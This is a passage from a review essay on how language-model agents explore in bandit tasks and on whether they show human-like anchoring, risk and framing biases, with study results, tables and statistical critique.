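The small model performed as well as the large one when given a good summary, and the large model with a bad summary performed worse than the small one with none. The choice of summary mattered more than the choice of model. This supports the engineers' claim that prompts and surrounding software matter, but also the objection that designing them is the hard part.

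Contextual bandits can be summarized compactly when rewards are a weighted sum of the context. The LinUCB algorithm can then keep running totals for each arm without losing any information it needs. With five context numbers, that comes to 20 distinct totals per arm, or 600 for 30 films. Nie and colleagues considered printing these totals but decided against it because they would be hard for language models to interpret. A program that stores the totals can also compute the reward estimates from them with one short calculation.

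In the two film tasks, software calculated LinUCB's estimate and exploration bonus for every film and printed both for the agents. Pro's win rate rose from 7.1% to 64.3% and Flash's from 0% to 46.4%, while LinUCB on its own won 96.4%. There were only 28 comparisons per agent, but gains this large (from 2 wins to 18 for Pro) are hard to attribute to luck. They are also much larger than the gains in the tasks without contexts, where software did far less of the work.

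A summary may not need careful design to help. JafariRaviz and colleagues periodically replaced the transcript of a search with a short hand-off note, generated from the earlier queries and their scores. Qwen2.5-7B then did better on every task and at every difficulty, which narrowed but did not close its gap with simple programs. When the goal is to find one high-scoring answer, past attempts and their scores are the obvious things to record. It is less clear what to record when rewards are noisy or contexts change.

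### Letting an algorithm choose

If models are poor at the calculations needed to choose between options, software can make the choices and leave the models the part that involves language. Harris and Slivkins call a model in this role an exploration oracle. They ask it once for a few promising options, and UCB then chooses among those options for 1,000 rounds without the model being shown any rewards.

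One of the study's tasks has 1,682 films. UCB starts by trying every option once, so it would run out of rounds before it had tried them all. Algorithms for very large sets of options usually exploit the fact that similar options give similar rewards, and they can measure similarity by turning each label into a list of numbers, called an embedding. But the embedding in this study has 384 numbers, and even a grid with two values for each number would have more than $10^{115}$ points. A language model avoids the problem because it has already learned something about what the labels mean.

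The researchers ran the film task for 943 users. Lists of ten films from two small models, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral-7B, earned about 672 and 735 points over 1,000 rounds, with ratings scaled from 0 to 1. Ten random films earned 570. With lists of 19 films, the models earned 678 and 675, against 617 for one random film from each of the 19 genres. The prompt contained nothing about the user's taste, so the models' advantage probably came from knowing which films people tend to like. Telling the models to ignore popularity did not significantly change the rewards, but they may not be able to follow that instruction.

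In a second task, GPT-4o read the abstracts of research papers and proposed titles, which were rewarded for similarity to the real ones. All the papers dated from after the model's training data ended. Averaged over six physics categories for which Harris and Slivkins print results, the reward per round was 0.74 with five proposals, 0.70 with a single proposal, and 0.43 with five titles that a retrieval program picked from other papers. Using UCB to choose among five proposals therefore added little to the reward from one.

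In the third task, the models gave short answers to questions such as how to define success, and were rewarded for similarity to a contrarian answer written by GPT-4. They scored between 0.5 and 0.6, while random points in the embedding scored below 0.1. That baseline is too easy to beat, because two random directions in 384 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about ±0.05. The film task is therefore the best evidence that a model can usefully narrow a large set of options, though the results point the same way in all three tasks.

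A model can also supply beliefs about the arms. Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, asked a model several times what reward each arm would bring. They took the average of its answers, $\hat\mu_a$, and their spread, $\hat\sigma_a$, and let a program pick the arm with the highest

$$S(a) = \hat\mu_a + \beta\hat\sigma_a.$$

This method is UCB with the usual exploration bonus replaced by the variation among the model's repeated estimates. The risk is that if the model gives the same wrong estimate every time, the bonus is zero and nothing pushes it to explore.

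The method still did well where rewards depended on language. In a synthetic film task with rewards extracted from text, one version had a total regret of 2.6, against 10.2 for LinUCB. Where rewards were a simple weighted sum of numbers, LinUCB did best. Berdica and colleagues found that, for classifying customer complaints and questions, numerical bandits using text embeddings, which don't need a model that generates text, matched or beat the language-model methods at a fraction of the cost.

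The same division of labour extends to tasks in which actions have delayed effects. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors* (2024), a language model proposes actions, and a learned estimate of their long-run value reweights the proposals. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement for future work, in which language models shape goals and starting beliefs and efficient bandit updates remain the core. In all such systems, the algorithm cannot choose an option that the model never proposed, and misleading labels could lead the model to propose poor options.

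### Posterior sampling in three roles

In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) had language models carry out each step of a known algorithm, posterior sampling, instead of devising their own exploration strategy. Posterior sampling extends Thompson sampling to tasks with several moves. The agent draws one complete hypothesis about how the task works before each attempt, acts as if it were true, and revises its beliefs afterwards. Three language models do this without being prompted to explore: one keeps the beliefs as written text, another writes a hypothesis that fits them, and a third picks the moves.

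They tested the system on the five-button task from the GPT-4 experiments. The belief about each button starts as the text "Beta(1,1)", which denotes a distribution that treats all payout rates as equally likely. After $s$ rewards and $f$ failures, the distribution should become Beta$(1+s,\,1+f)$, and the first model made this update correctly.

Drawing the hypothesis was harder. Suppose blue has given a reward three times in five presses and green is untried. Blue's distribution is Beta(4,3), with a mean of 0.57, and green's mean is 0.5. A random draw for green beats one for blue with probability $1 - 4/7$, or about 43%. If the model writes down typical values instead of drawing at random, blue gets the higher number every time and the agent becomes greedy. Something like this happened in many runs, even at a temperature of 1. At 1.2, the system explored much more like Thompson sampling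 and had lower regret over 100 rounds. This was the best of four temperatures, with 20 runs each, and Arumugam and Griffiths warn against claiming superiority from so few runs.

The method is more useful in tasks where the classical algorithm is hard to apply. In one task, the agent had eight attempts to find a code of three different digits, out of 720 possibilities, with feedback on each digit. In another, it had six attempts to guess a five-letter word, as in Wordle. Posterior sampling explored more effectively than the other language-model agents in both. Even with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, the best of those agents did not significantly outperform posterior sampling with GPT-4o. One of the other agents, Reflexion, has a model write advice to itself after each attempt. Early on, when the advice mattered most, it was mostly general advice to try untested digits or letters, with no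 plan for doing so.

The system was less reliable on tasks with chance events. In RiverSwim, an agent can drift downstream for a reward of 0.005 or swim upstream for a reward of 1 at the far end, but each upstream stroke succeeds only 35% of the time. On a river with three positions, the system failed with GPT-4o, and its regret grew almost linearly. With o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, it matched classical posterior sampling, but it failed again when the river had four positions. The written beliefs gave some probability to impossible moves, and the model that chose the actions often planned badly even when its hypothesis was accurate. Arumugam and Griffiths expect better models to solve this, as o1-mini did for the shorter river.

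The agent's starting beliefs can also be wrong. In a customer-service task, the agent had 20 turns to ask questions or suggest fixes, and GPT-4o wrote the initial list of possible causes. The list sometimes omitted the real cause, and posterior sampling has no built-in way to add it. The system far outperformed the other agents only when the experimenters, who knew the real cause, made sure the list included it.

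The system also has the weaknesses of the algorithm it follows. Arumugam and Griffiths built a bandit with ten ordinary arms, one of which always pays 1 while the rest pay 0, and an eleventh arm whose small payout reveals which one pays 1. The sensible first move is to pull the eleventh arm. Posterior sampling never pulls it, because it cannot be the best arm under any hypothesis. A different algorithm, which weighs the expected loss from each action against the information it would bring, chose the eleventh arm first when language models supplied both estimates. It needed both estimates for every available action, so the computation grows with the number of actions.

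## Do labels, order and first rewards anchor the agent's choices?

An agent without a scaffold starts with beliefs, as the posterior-sampling system did in the customer-service task. It takes them from the wording of its task and may keep them after the rewards contradict them.

People anchor when they fail to move far enough from a starting point. Similarly, an agent is anchored if evidence already in its prompt changes its choices less than it should. An agent is not yet anchored if it bases its first guess on a label, or if it stays on its first arm because it has no evidence about the others.

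### Why a name cannot sway UCB

UCB uses only an arm's average reward and its number of pulls, so renaming the arms can affect only how the program breaks ties. A language model's answer depends on the whole prompt, including the arms' names, and a word like "excellent" usually accompanies good outcomes in ordinary text. Austin and colleagues call the resulting expectations semantic priors. Their "semantic bandit" adds arm labels and a background story to the usual arms and rewards.

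Even labels without an obvious meaning can affect an agent's choices. Gemma 2 tried far more arms when they were labelled with numbers instead of colours. *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology tasks for language models, labelled its slot machines with randomly chosen letters so that a model's bias toward one letter would not distort the results.

### Three arms and a misleading label

The main test by Austin and colleagues lasts ten rounds and has three arms that pay 75, 50 and 25 points. Rewards do not vary in the main runs, so a single pull shows exactly what an arm pays. The prompt gives a summarised history and follows the design that had worked for GPT-4.

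The labels are ranks (such as "Highest Reward"), adjectives ("excellent" or "awful"), names that require some world knowledge to interpret, or random six-character strings. The names that require world knowledge are fields such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert" in a farming story, and garments that suit the customer's weather to different degrees in a clothing story. Helpful labels match the rewards, while misleading ones swap the labels of the best and worst arms.

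Normalised regret divides an agent's regret by the 500 points that it would lose by always choosing the worst arm. Random choice scores 0.50 on average. UCB tries each arm once, which costs 25 points on the middle arm and 50 on the worst, and then stays with the best:

$$\frac{25 + 50}{500} = 0.15.$$

| Model | Story and labels | Helpful | Misleading | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Plain bandit, ranks | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
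| Qwen3-32B | Farm, fields | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-32B | Clothing, garments | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Plain bandit, ranks | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Farm, fields | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Clothing, garments | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Plain bandit, ranks | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Farm, fields | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
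| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Clothing, garments | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

When the arms had random strings as labels, Qwen tried all three and matched UCB. With helpful ranks as labels, it chose the best arm from the start and never switched, so it beat UCB by not spending rounds on exploring. With misleading ranks, it tried only 1.7 arms on average and did much worse than random choice. Adjectives had a weaker effect, with regret of 0.09 when they were helpful and 0.29 when they were misleading. Misleading ranks did more harm when Qwen was given a raw history, and it then stayed on the worst arm for all ten rounds in every run.

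In the farming story, OLMo tried only 1.4 arms on average even when the labels were random strings. An agent that picks an arm at random and never leaves it scores 0.50, close to OLMo's 0.47. The labels therefore did little to reduce OLMo's exploration in that story and mostly determined which arm it got stuck on.

Austin and colleagues count any influence of the labels as a departure from reward-driven choice. That seems too strict, because a button marked "Highest Reward" is a sensible one to press first. Suppose an agent has pressed it once and believes with probability $q$ that the ranks are right, and otherwise that the top and bottom ones are swapped. Let $d$ be the gap between the best and worst arms. Trying "Lowest Reward" once costs $d$ if the ranks are right and gains $d$ in each of the nine remaining rounds if they are swapped, so it pays when

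$$9(1-q)\,d > q\,d, \qquad \text{that is, when } q < 0.9.$$

An agent should therefore be more than 90% sure of the labels before it skips the check. The prompt gives no grounds for such confidence, because it describes the arms' average rewards as unknown. Other tasks do link labels to rewards. In *RAGEN* (2025), a study of training agents by reinforcement learning, the prompt for the two-armed bandit states that rewards are related to the arms' names and asks the model to analyse what the names mean, so an agent that ignored them would be discarding evidence.

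### Where Gemini still went wrong

Gemini matched UCB with random strings and with both helpful and misleading adjectives in all three stories. Its score of 0.27 with misleading ranks is weak evidence of a bias. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times and say that firm statistical claims need more runs. Two runs stuck on the worst arm would be enough to produce that average, but the differences of 0.6 or more for Qwen and OLMo are too large to explain this way.

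Gemini had more trouble with the clothing story. In one run the customer wanted a shirt for cold weather. A flannel shirt had given a reward of 25 and a midweight T-shirt 50, while the untried tank top would have given 75. In its written reasoning, Gemini called the tank top "objectively the worst choice" for the cold and ruled out trying it. It then went back to the flannel shirt, which had already given low rewards twice, because flannel suited the climate and its true average reward might be higher.

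Refusing to try the tank top reflects a strong prior, and in a real shop that choice would usually be right. Going back to the flannel shirt is closer to anchoring, because the model had contrary evidence and gave it too little weight. No people did the task, so it is unclear whether a shop assistant would have done better.

Misleading ranks also affected Gemini more when there were more arms. With five arms and misleading ranks in the plain bandit, its regret was 0.60 and it tried an average of 2.67 arms. An average over ten runs would have at most one decimal place, so at least one run is probably missing from the 2.67 figure.

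Austin and colleagues limited Qwen and OLMo to 150 tokens of reasoning per choice but left Gemini unlimited, so Gemini's advantage may come as much from longer reasoning as from the model itself. Larger Qwen models were not consistently more resistant to misleading ranks. With such ranks in the plain bandit, regret was 0.95 for the 8B model, 0.49 for the 14B and 0.79 for the 32B.

### Learning when names mean nothing

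An agent that relies on category names might be unable to learn without them. Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, using classification tasks with up to 150 categories. The model reads a query, chooses a category and learns only whether its choice was right. With the real category names, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 6.2% to 72.2% on a task with 77 categories of banking question.

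They then replaced the names with arbitrary numbers. On the task with 150 categories, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 0.8%, about chance, to 27.6% over 10,000 examples. It made no progress when the prompt left out the rewards, so it had learned from them. Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B did well if the prompt began with one correct example per category, but struggled when it had to find the right categories by trial and error.

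Models can therefore learn without meaningful names, but such names can remove much of the need to explore. A model can guess which queries fit a category called "calendar update", but it has to test "label 1047" against all of them. The models in the 150-category task were small ones from 2024. Qwen3's success with random strings shows that a newer model can manage without meaningful names when there are only three arms, which is a far easier search.

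Both methods that worked for Monea and colleagues kept only successes in the prompt. When the prompt also included every failure, the models learned almost nothing. A wrong guess rules out only one of 150 categories, so failures contain little information in this task, but that doesn't explain why including them hurt learning.

### A warning and an instruction to explore

Austin and colleagues added a warning to the prompt that action names might be misleading and need not correlate with reward. In a second version, they followed the warning with "Make sure to explore". They did not test this instruction by itself. The table shows normalised regret for each version.

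| Model, story and labels | Labels are | Neither | Warning | Warning and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, plain bandit, ranks | Helpful | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| | Misleading | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, farm, fields | Helpful | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| | Misleading | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| OLMo, clothing, ranks | Helpful | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| | Misleading | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Gemini, clothing, garments | Helpful | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
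| | Misleading | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The warning was unreliable. It removed most of Gemini's problem with clothing but hardly helped OLMo, and Qwen did worse with it in the farming story, although with ten runs that could be chance. The instruction worked more consistently, with regret of about 0.25 under misleading labels for every model. It also helped when the options had random strings instead of meaningful labels, reducing OLMo's regret in the farming story from 0.47 to 0.16.

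The instructions worked better here than similar ones did with Gemma 2, but this task makes exploring unusually simple. With three arms and no noise, an agent has finished exploring once it has pulled each arm, and it never has to decide whether an early bad result was bad luck.

Both additions usually raised regret when the labels were helpful. Since they are meant to protect against misleading labels, whether they are worth adding depends on how often labels mislead in the environment where the agent will work. Tests that use only helpful labels can't show whether the protection is worthwhile, because an agent may score well in them without having learned anything from the rewards.

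### Why negative rewards set off exploration

Austin and colleagues also ran the task with 100 subtracted from every reward, which made the rewards -25, -50 and -75. The gaps between the arms stay the same, so UCB behaves as before, but the models explored much more. Qwen's regret fell from 0.79 to 0.17 in the plain bandit with misleading ranks, OLMo's from 0.47 to 0.14 on the farm with random strings, and Gemini's from 0.56 to 0.27 with misleading garments.

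To separate the sign of a reward from its size, one experiment forced the first choice to be the arm with the attractive label and set its reward to a value between -2 and 2, with 20 runs per setting. Qwen and OLMo were much more likely to try another arm in the next round if the reward was below zero. Gemini showed this pattern only with the garments. The size of the reward had no consistent effect.

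Austin and colleagues suggest that models judge a reward against an expected scale, which they pick up from the way people usually write about rewards. A simpler learner, which assumes that an untried arm yields 0 and always picks the arm that looks best, would behave similarly. After a first reward of 25, it would keep choosing the same arm, because 25 is more than 0. After a first reward of -75, it would switch arms until it had tried them all. Its average regret would be 0.50 with positive rewards and 0.15 with negative ones, close to OLMo's 0.47 and 0.14 on the farm.

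When Austin and colleagues divided the positive rewards by 100, OLMo tried 2.7 arms on the farm instead of 1.4. Assuming that unknown arms give zero cannot fully explain this change, because 0.25 is still more than 0. The model seems to treat 75 points as a good result and 0.75 as a less convincing one, which fits the idea of an expected scale.

The anchor here, if there is one, is the value the model expects from arms it has not tried, rather than the first reward. A program of a few lines can also show the effect of the rewards' sign, so that effect is not peculiar to language models. The response to changing only the units is more distinctive, because it requires some idea of a typical score.

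### Planet X before planet Y

Austin and colleagues shuffled the arms at the start of every run, which keeps their order from favouring one arm on average. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* kept the order fixed. In its prompt, a space explorer chooses between Planet X and Planet Y, always named in that order, and each visit yields 100 gold coins or nothing. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 each played 200 runs of 100 rounds in every condition. They could answer with only one token, so they had no room to reason.

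In one condition, both planets gave a reward 25% of the time. The models nearly always chose planet X first and then rarely switched. The table gives results at temperature 0. A run is "one-sided" if at least 80% of its visits were to one planet.

| Model | One-sided runs | Switches after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 95% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 9% |

People in an earlier experiment split their choices 49% to 51%, and individuals mostly stayed fairly close to even. Choosing one planet most of the time doesn't reduce the total reward when both are equally rewarding, so it is not a mistake in itself, but an agent that does this would hardly notice if the other planet were better.

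The study concludes that the models amplified the order of the options into stubborn preferences. Order alone cannot account for this, because many runs settled on Y. Gemini's share of visits to X was only 61% at temperature 0, and at temperature 1 GPT-4.1's was 55% and DeepSeek's 50%. Imagine an agent that starts with X, alternates until one planet pays and then stays there for good. If the planets pay with probabilities $p_X$ and $p_Y$, it settles on X with probability

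$$\frac{p_X}{1-(1-p_X)(1-p_Y)} = \frac{0.25}{1-0.75^2} \approx 57\%.$$

It would see three failures on average before the first reward and about 75 over the whole run, so it would switch after roughly 4% of failures. Both figures are close to what the models did. The first planet to give a reward may therefore matter more than the first planet named. The fit is not exact, since DeepSeek and Gemini still switched occasionally after a warm-up in about a third of runs. A match between averages also cannot establish how the models choose.

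An agent that always picks the option with the highest estimated value, and values untried options at 0, locks in the same way. An early reward can decide the whole run even if the agent gives it no extra weight, because the agent never collects the evidence that would correct its first estimate. By the standard used for people, this is a failure to explore, even though the result looks like anchoring.

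In the other condition, planet X gave a reward 75% of the time and planet Y 25%. At temperature 0, the models chose X in 95% to 98% of rounds, and DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 1% to 2% of failures. They rarely checked Y again, but this did little harm because they had tried the better planet first. Putting the better planet second would be a more revealing test, because the stay-with-the-first-winner rule would then settle on the worse planet in about 31% of runs, compared with 8% in the order the experiment used.

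Raising the temperature to 2 made Gemini switch after about half of its failures but also after a third of its successes, and its rewards fell from 74 to 50 per run. The study attributes the drop to invalid answers, but only around 2% of answers were invalid, which could explain a loss of about two rewards per run. Indiscriminate switching must account for much more of the drop.

The habit of starting with X may have little to do with human psychology. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) cites earlier findings that language models pick the first labels in a list more often, and notes that low numbers, as in "Label 1", are also more common in text. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained networks to recall lists. A network that read only from left to right strongly favoured the first items, but T5, which reads in both directions, did not. This suggests that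 how a network processes text can cause the preference, at least in recall. The planets experiment cannot distinguish a preference for the first position from one for the letter X, and its paper leaves changes to the prompt for future work.

### Early evidence and stated numbers

A better test of anchoring on early outcomes looks at how agents weigh evidence that they have actually seen. Guiomar and colleagues did this for the task in which one of four buttons is biased towards red. They fitted a memory parameter $\beta$ to each model's choices. At 0, all evidence counts equally. Below 0, the evidence from round $u$ has the weight

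$$w_u = e^{\beta(u-1)},$$

so later evidence counts for less. With $\beta = -0.2$, a result in round 11 has 14% of the weight of one in round 1. A positive $\beta$ means that the agent forgets old results instead.

Weaker models often had values well away from 0, but in both directions, so overweighting early evidence is not a general trait of language models. In one game played by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the evidence first favoured button C, then shifted towards button A from about round 11. At the low reasoning setting, the model's fitted memory and the pattern of activity inside the network both still favoured C. This meets the definition of anchoring, though it is a single game. The agents Horowitz and Plonsky tested had the opposite fault of following the latest outcome.

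People may not anchor much on early outcomes either. Ludvig, McMillan and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice*, changed the order in which people experienced different odds and found no lasting effect of the early rounds in two experiments with 382 participants. *The road not taken*, a study of people in a two-armed bandit, predicted that a lopsided first impression would persist when rewards were frequent and fade when they were rare. The models choosing between two planets kept their first impression even when three in four visits gave no reward.

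The closest match to human anchoring comes from repeated choices of a quantity. In the newsvendor problem, a shop orders stock before it knows the demand. If each missed sale costs $c_u$ and each unsold item costs $c_o$, the best order $q^*$ satisfies

$$P(\text{demand} \le q^*) = \frac{c_u}{c_u + c_o}.$$

People deciding how much stock to order tend to stay too close to the average demand. For example, if demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 300 and a missed sale costs three times as much as an unsold item, a shop should order 225. In *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025), the models' orders also clustered around the average of 150, even when the best order was 225, and their errors were often larger than people's. The models did not fully match people's behavior, though, because they did not always order too little when profits per item were high. *AIM-Bench* (2025), which tested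 models as inventory managers, found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 also stayed too close to demand figures, and that encouraging them to reflect only partly reduced the bias.

These errors resemble human errors in the same task, so they are more plausible examples of anchoring than the preference for Planet X. But the number in the classic anchoring experiment came from a wheel and had no bearing on the question. Average demand is relevant to how much a shop should order, so a model that orders 150 may be matching expected sales and ignoring the profit on each item.

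## Do agents take risks and react to framing as people do?

Most tests of risk-taking in language models state the odds in the prompt, much as the shop in the newsvendor problem knows the odds of each level of demand before it orders. A bandit agent has to learn its odds from outcomes. In most of these tests, the model also answers only once, so no earlier choice affects what it sees. Such tests can show how a model responds to a gamble, but they reveal little about how an agent behaves when its earlier bets determine how much it has left. Evidence about that comes mainly from gambling games with many rounds, and there is much less of it.

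### The same gamble as odds and as a record

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models the same gambles in two formats. One states the odds, and the other lists 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn from those odds. The model chooses once and never gathers the evidence itself, whereas the agents that underweighted rare outcomes in Horowitz and Plonsky's study chose repeatedly. Ge and colleagues therefore call the difference in choices between the two formats a description-history gap, which is related to the description-experience gap in people.

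They used three pairs of options, each in a version with gains and a version in which the same amounts are losses.

| Option A | Option B | Expected payoff of A | Expected payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with probability 33% | 96 with probability 34% | 33.00 | 32.64 |
| 5,000 with probability 80% | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 7 with probability 10% | 4 with probability 20% | 0.70 | 0.80 |

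Each model answered 324 versions of these questions, ten times each. Ge and colleagues used two benchmarks: 360 people in the United States who chose between the same pairs, and a rule that always picks the option with the higher expected payoff. To compare two choosers, they calculated how often each chose a given option in each version and correlated these rates across versions.

The seven leading models fell into two groups. The reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the payoff-maximising rule, while the conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) had correlations below 0.5. Correlations between models were above 0.8 within each group and mostly 0.6 or lower across groups. Neither group was much like people, but the conversational models were closer than the reasoning models. Claude Haiku 4.5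 was the closest, with a correlation of 0.42.

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the rule of maximising expected payoff, but the pairs were meant to bring out human departures from that rule. In the first pair, the expected payoffs are 33 and 32.64, a difference of about 1% that a sensible person might ignore. The result is good evidence that reasoning models calculate expected payoffs and act on them, but it doesn't show how far people fall short of the rule in ordinary choices.

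When a history of outcomes replaced the stated odds, all seven leading models followed the payoff-maximising rule less closely and chose more like people. The shift was moderate for the reasoning models and large for the conversational ones. Smaller open reasoning models also shifted a lot, so reasoning alone does not prevent it. People also chose differently when given a history, but in this experiment they moved closer to the rule.

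The two formats also carry different information. If each option in the first pair gets 20 random payoffs, the option with the lower expected payoff has the higher average about 46% of the time, so even an unbiased chooser could prefer different options in the two formats. The model also has to average the history, and a third of the prompts allowed it to write only "A" or "B". Errors in averaging could explain much of the conversational models' shift, as they explained part of GPT-4's trouble with raw histories in bandit tasks.

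Ge and colleagues compared related open models and concluded that training in mathematical reasoning is the main difference between the two groups. For instance, the ordinary tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B behaves like a conversational model, while the mathematical version behaves like a reasoning model. The conclusion is less clear for Olmo-3-7B, because its developers built the conversational version from the reasoning version, yet it still behaves like a conversational model. The text a model writes before it answers may affect its behavior more than its earlier training does.

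### When a gain becomes a loss

In the same study, the conversational models were highly sensitive to what Ge and colleagues call gain/loss framing, and the reasoning models were not. This test changes the outcome as well as the wording, from winning 3,500 to losing 3,500, whereas the disease problem changes only the wording.

The score also behaves differently from what its name suggests. If $p_{\text{gain}}$ and $p_{\text{loss}}$ are the shares choosing the same option in the two versions, the consistency score is one minus the average of

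$$\left|\,p_{\text{gain}} - (1 - p_{\text{loss}})\,\right|.$$

A payoff maximiser scores a perfect 1, because the better option among gains is the worse one among losses. The classic human pattern of caution with gains and risk-seeking with losses can also score 1, for example if 20% of people take the gamble of 5,000 over a sure 3,500 when both are gains and 80% take it when both are losses. That may be why people looked surprisingly consistent. An agent that always picks the first option listed scores 0. The conversational models' choices depended heavily on the order of the options, which may partly explain their low scores.

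The pairs cannot test loss aversion in its usual sense either, because none of them mixes a possible gain with a possible loss. Ge and colleagues fitted a choice model,

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(u(A) - u(B))}},$$

where $u$ is an option's subjective worth and $\beta$ measures decisiveness. At a $\beta$ of 0, every choice is a coin toss. With stated odds, people's $\beta$ was 96 for gains and 0.01 for losses, the lowest value the fit allowed. They chose firmly among gains and almost at random among losses. With histories, both values were 7.

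These fits are fragile, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. In the version above, people value 5,000 about 36% more than 3,500, but in a standard alternative that fits about as well, they value it only 1% more. Because the numbers depend so much on the choice of formula, they are weak evidence about why people and models choose as they do.

### Anchoring one way, framing the other

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* covers six biases in seven models from four families, including both reasoning models and models without a reasoning phase. It takes 30 short scenarios about managerial decisions from an existing benchmark, five for each bias. Every scenario has a neutral version and one with a manipulation, such as an irrelevant number or a change from gains to losses. The model answers on a scale of 7 or 11 points, and the bias score is

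$$s = k\,\frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n-1},$$

where $\mu_T$ and $\mu_C$ are the average answers with and without the manipulation and $n$ is the number of points. The factor $k$ is 1 or -1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the human direction.

The anchoring score was +0.163, a shift of about one point on the 7-point scale. It was positive in every model, from 0.11 in Qwen3's reasoning version to 0.20 in Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning. This fits the newsvendor results, but this test is closer to the classic human experiment because the anchor is supposed to be irrelevant to the answer.

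Framing scored -0.336, about two points on the 7-point scale in the direction opposite to people's. Loss aversion had the largest average in magnitude, -0.586, and was also negative in all seven models. But its 95% interval, -0.914 to +0.031, includes zero, so the experiment does not establish a reversal of loss aversion.

Each bias has only five scenarios. Collecting ten answers from each model under each condition measures the response to those five more precisely, but a general claim about loss aversion still rests on five averages, and these vary widely. The published test statistic implies a standard deviation of about 0.69 between scenarios. Since the mean is -0.586 and no score is below -1, at least one scenario must have moved the models in the human direction to produce that spread. If new scenarios had the same mean and spread, eight in total would be enough to reach the usual significance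 threshold, before correcting for testing six biases at once.

The meaning of a zero score for loss aversion is also unclear. The paper treats zero as unbiased, on the grounds that the manipulation is irrelevant, but it also suggests that a risk-neutral payoff maximiser would produce the negative scores. If so, the manipulation changes something relevant, and the models may just be calculating well. Reasoning models that maximise expected payoff would then do badly on this score and well on the one Ge and colleagues used.

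Larger reasoning budgets changed little. The experiment requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens, but only Claude's reasoning grew with the limit, from 0 to an average of 620 tokens. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every limit above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often did not keep to the limit and typically used between 1,000 and 1,700. The biases did not reliably shrink with more reasoning in any model. Signed scores for Claude and GPT-5.1 drifted slightly further from the human direction. For Claude, the fitted drift between no reasoning and 620 tokens was about -0.05, or half a point on the 11-point scale.

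Asking the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring in all five scenarios, but by only 0.015 on average, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect. With only five scenarios, the drop was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). These results don't rule out an effect of much longer reasoning, because the models mostly used fewer than 2,000 tokens.

### Six models that gamble to avoid losses

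*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) found large framing effects in the same direction as in people. Its four scenarios follow the disease problem, with 600 people, a $600,000 reserve fund, 600 units of equipment or 600 hectares of forest at risk. The safe option again saves a third, and the gamble saves all or nothing. Two scenarios give the gamble an exact one-in-three chance of success, and two give a range of 10% to 50%. Every scenario appeared in both a gain and a loss wording, so a difference between topics could not be mistaken for a framing effect.

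Before choosing, the model could open a limited number of seven information cards about matters such as costs, timing and the worst case. The limit was 0, 2, 3 or 4 cards. The table shows how often each model chose the safe option without cards, and the gap between the two wordings in percentage points.

| Model | Safe, gain wording | Safe, loss wording | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
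|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |

The gap was 50 points among people in the original disease experiment and 33 among the MTurk workers. Four of the six models reacted more strongly than the original participants, although the scenarios are not identical. Chandramouli and Gernand also tested 198 students, but the students saw the two gain scenarios first and two different loss scenarios afterwards, so the effect of wording cannot be separated from the effects of topic and fatigue. When the students opened no more than one card, the gap was 19 points.

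The cards apparently reduced the framing effect, but this is hard to interpret because they were not neutral. Most gave reasons against the gamble, and nearly every run with three or four cards included the worst case. A model that leans towards gambling under loss wording would become more cautious after reading them even if the wording still affected it as much as before. The no-card prompt also had a different format. In GPT-4o-mini, the gap grew again as more cards became available and was larger with four cards than with none.

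For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap that remained with cards came from one scenario, the outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". Without that scenario, the two models' gaps were at most 3 points. The outbreak scenario is the one most like the famous disease problem, so the models may be repeating a textbook pattern, or they may be reacting to the mention of deaths. Chandramouli and Gernand did not test either explanation.

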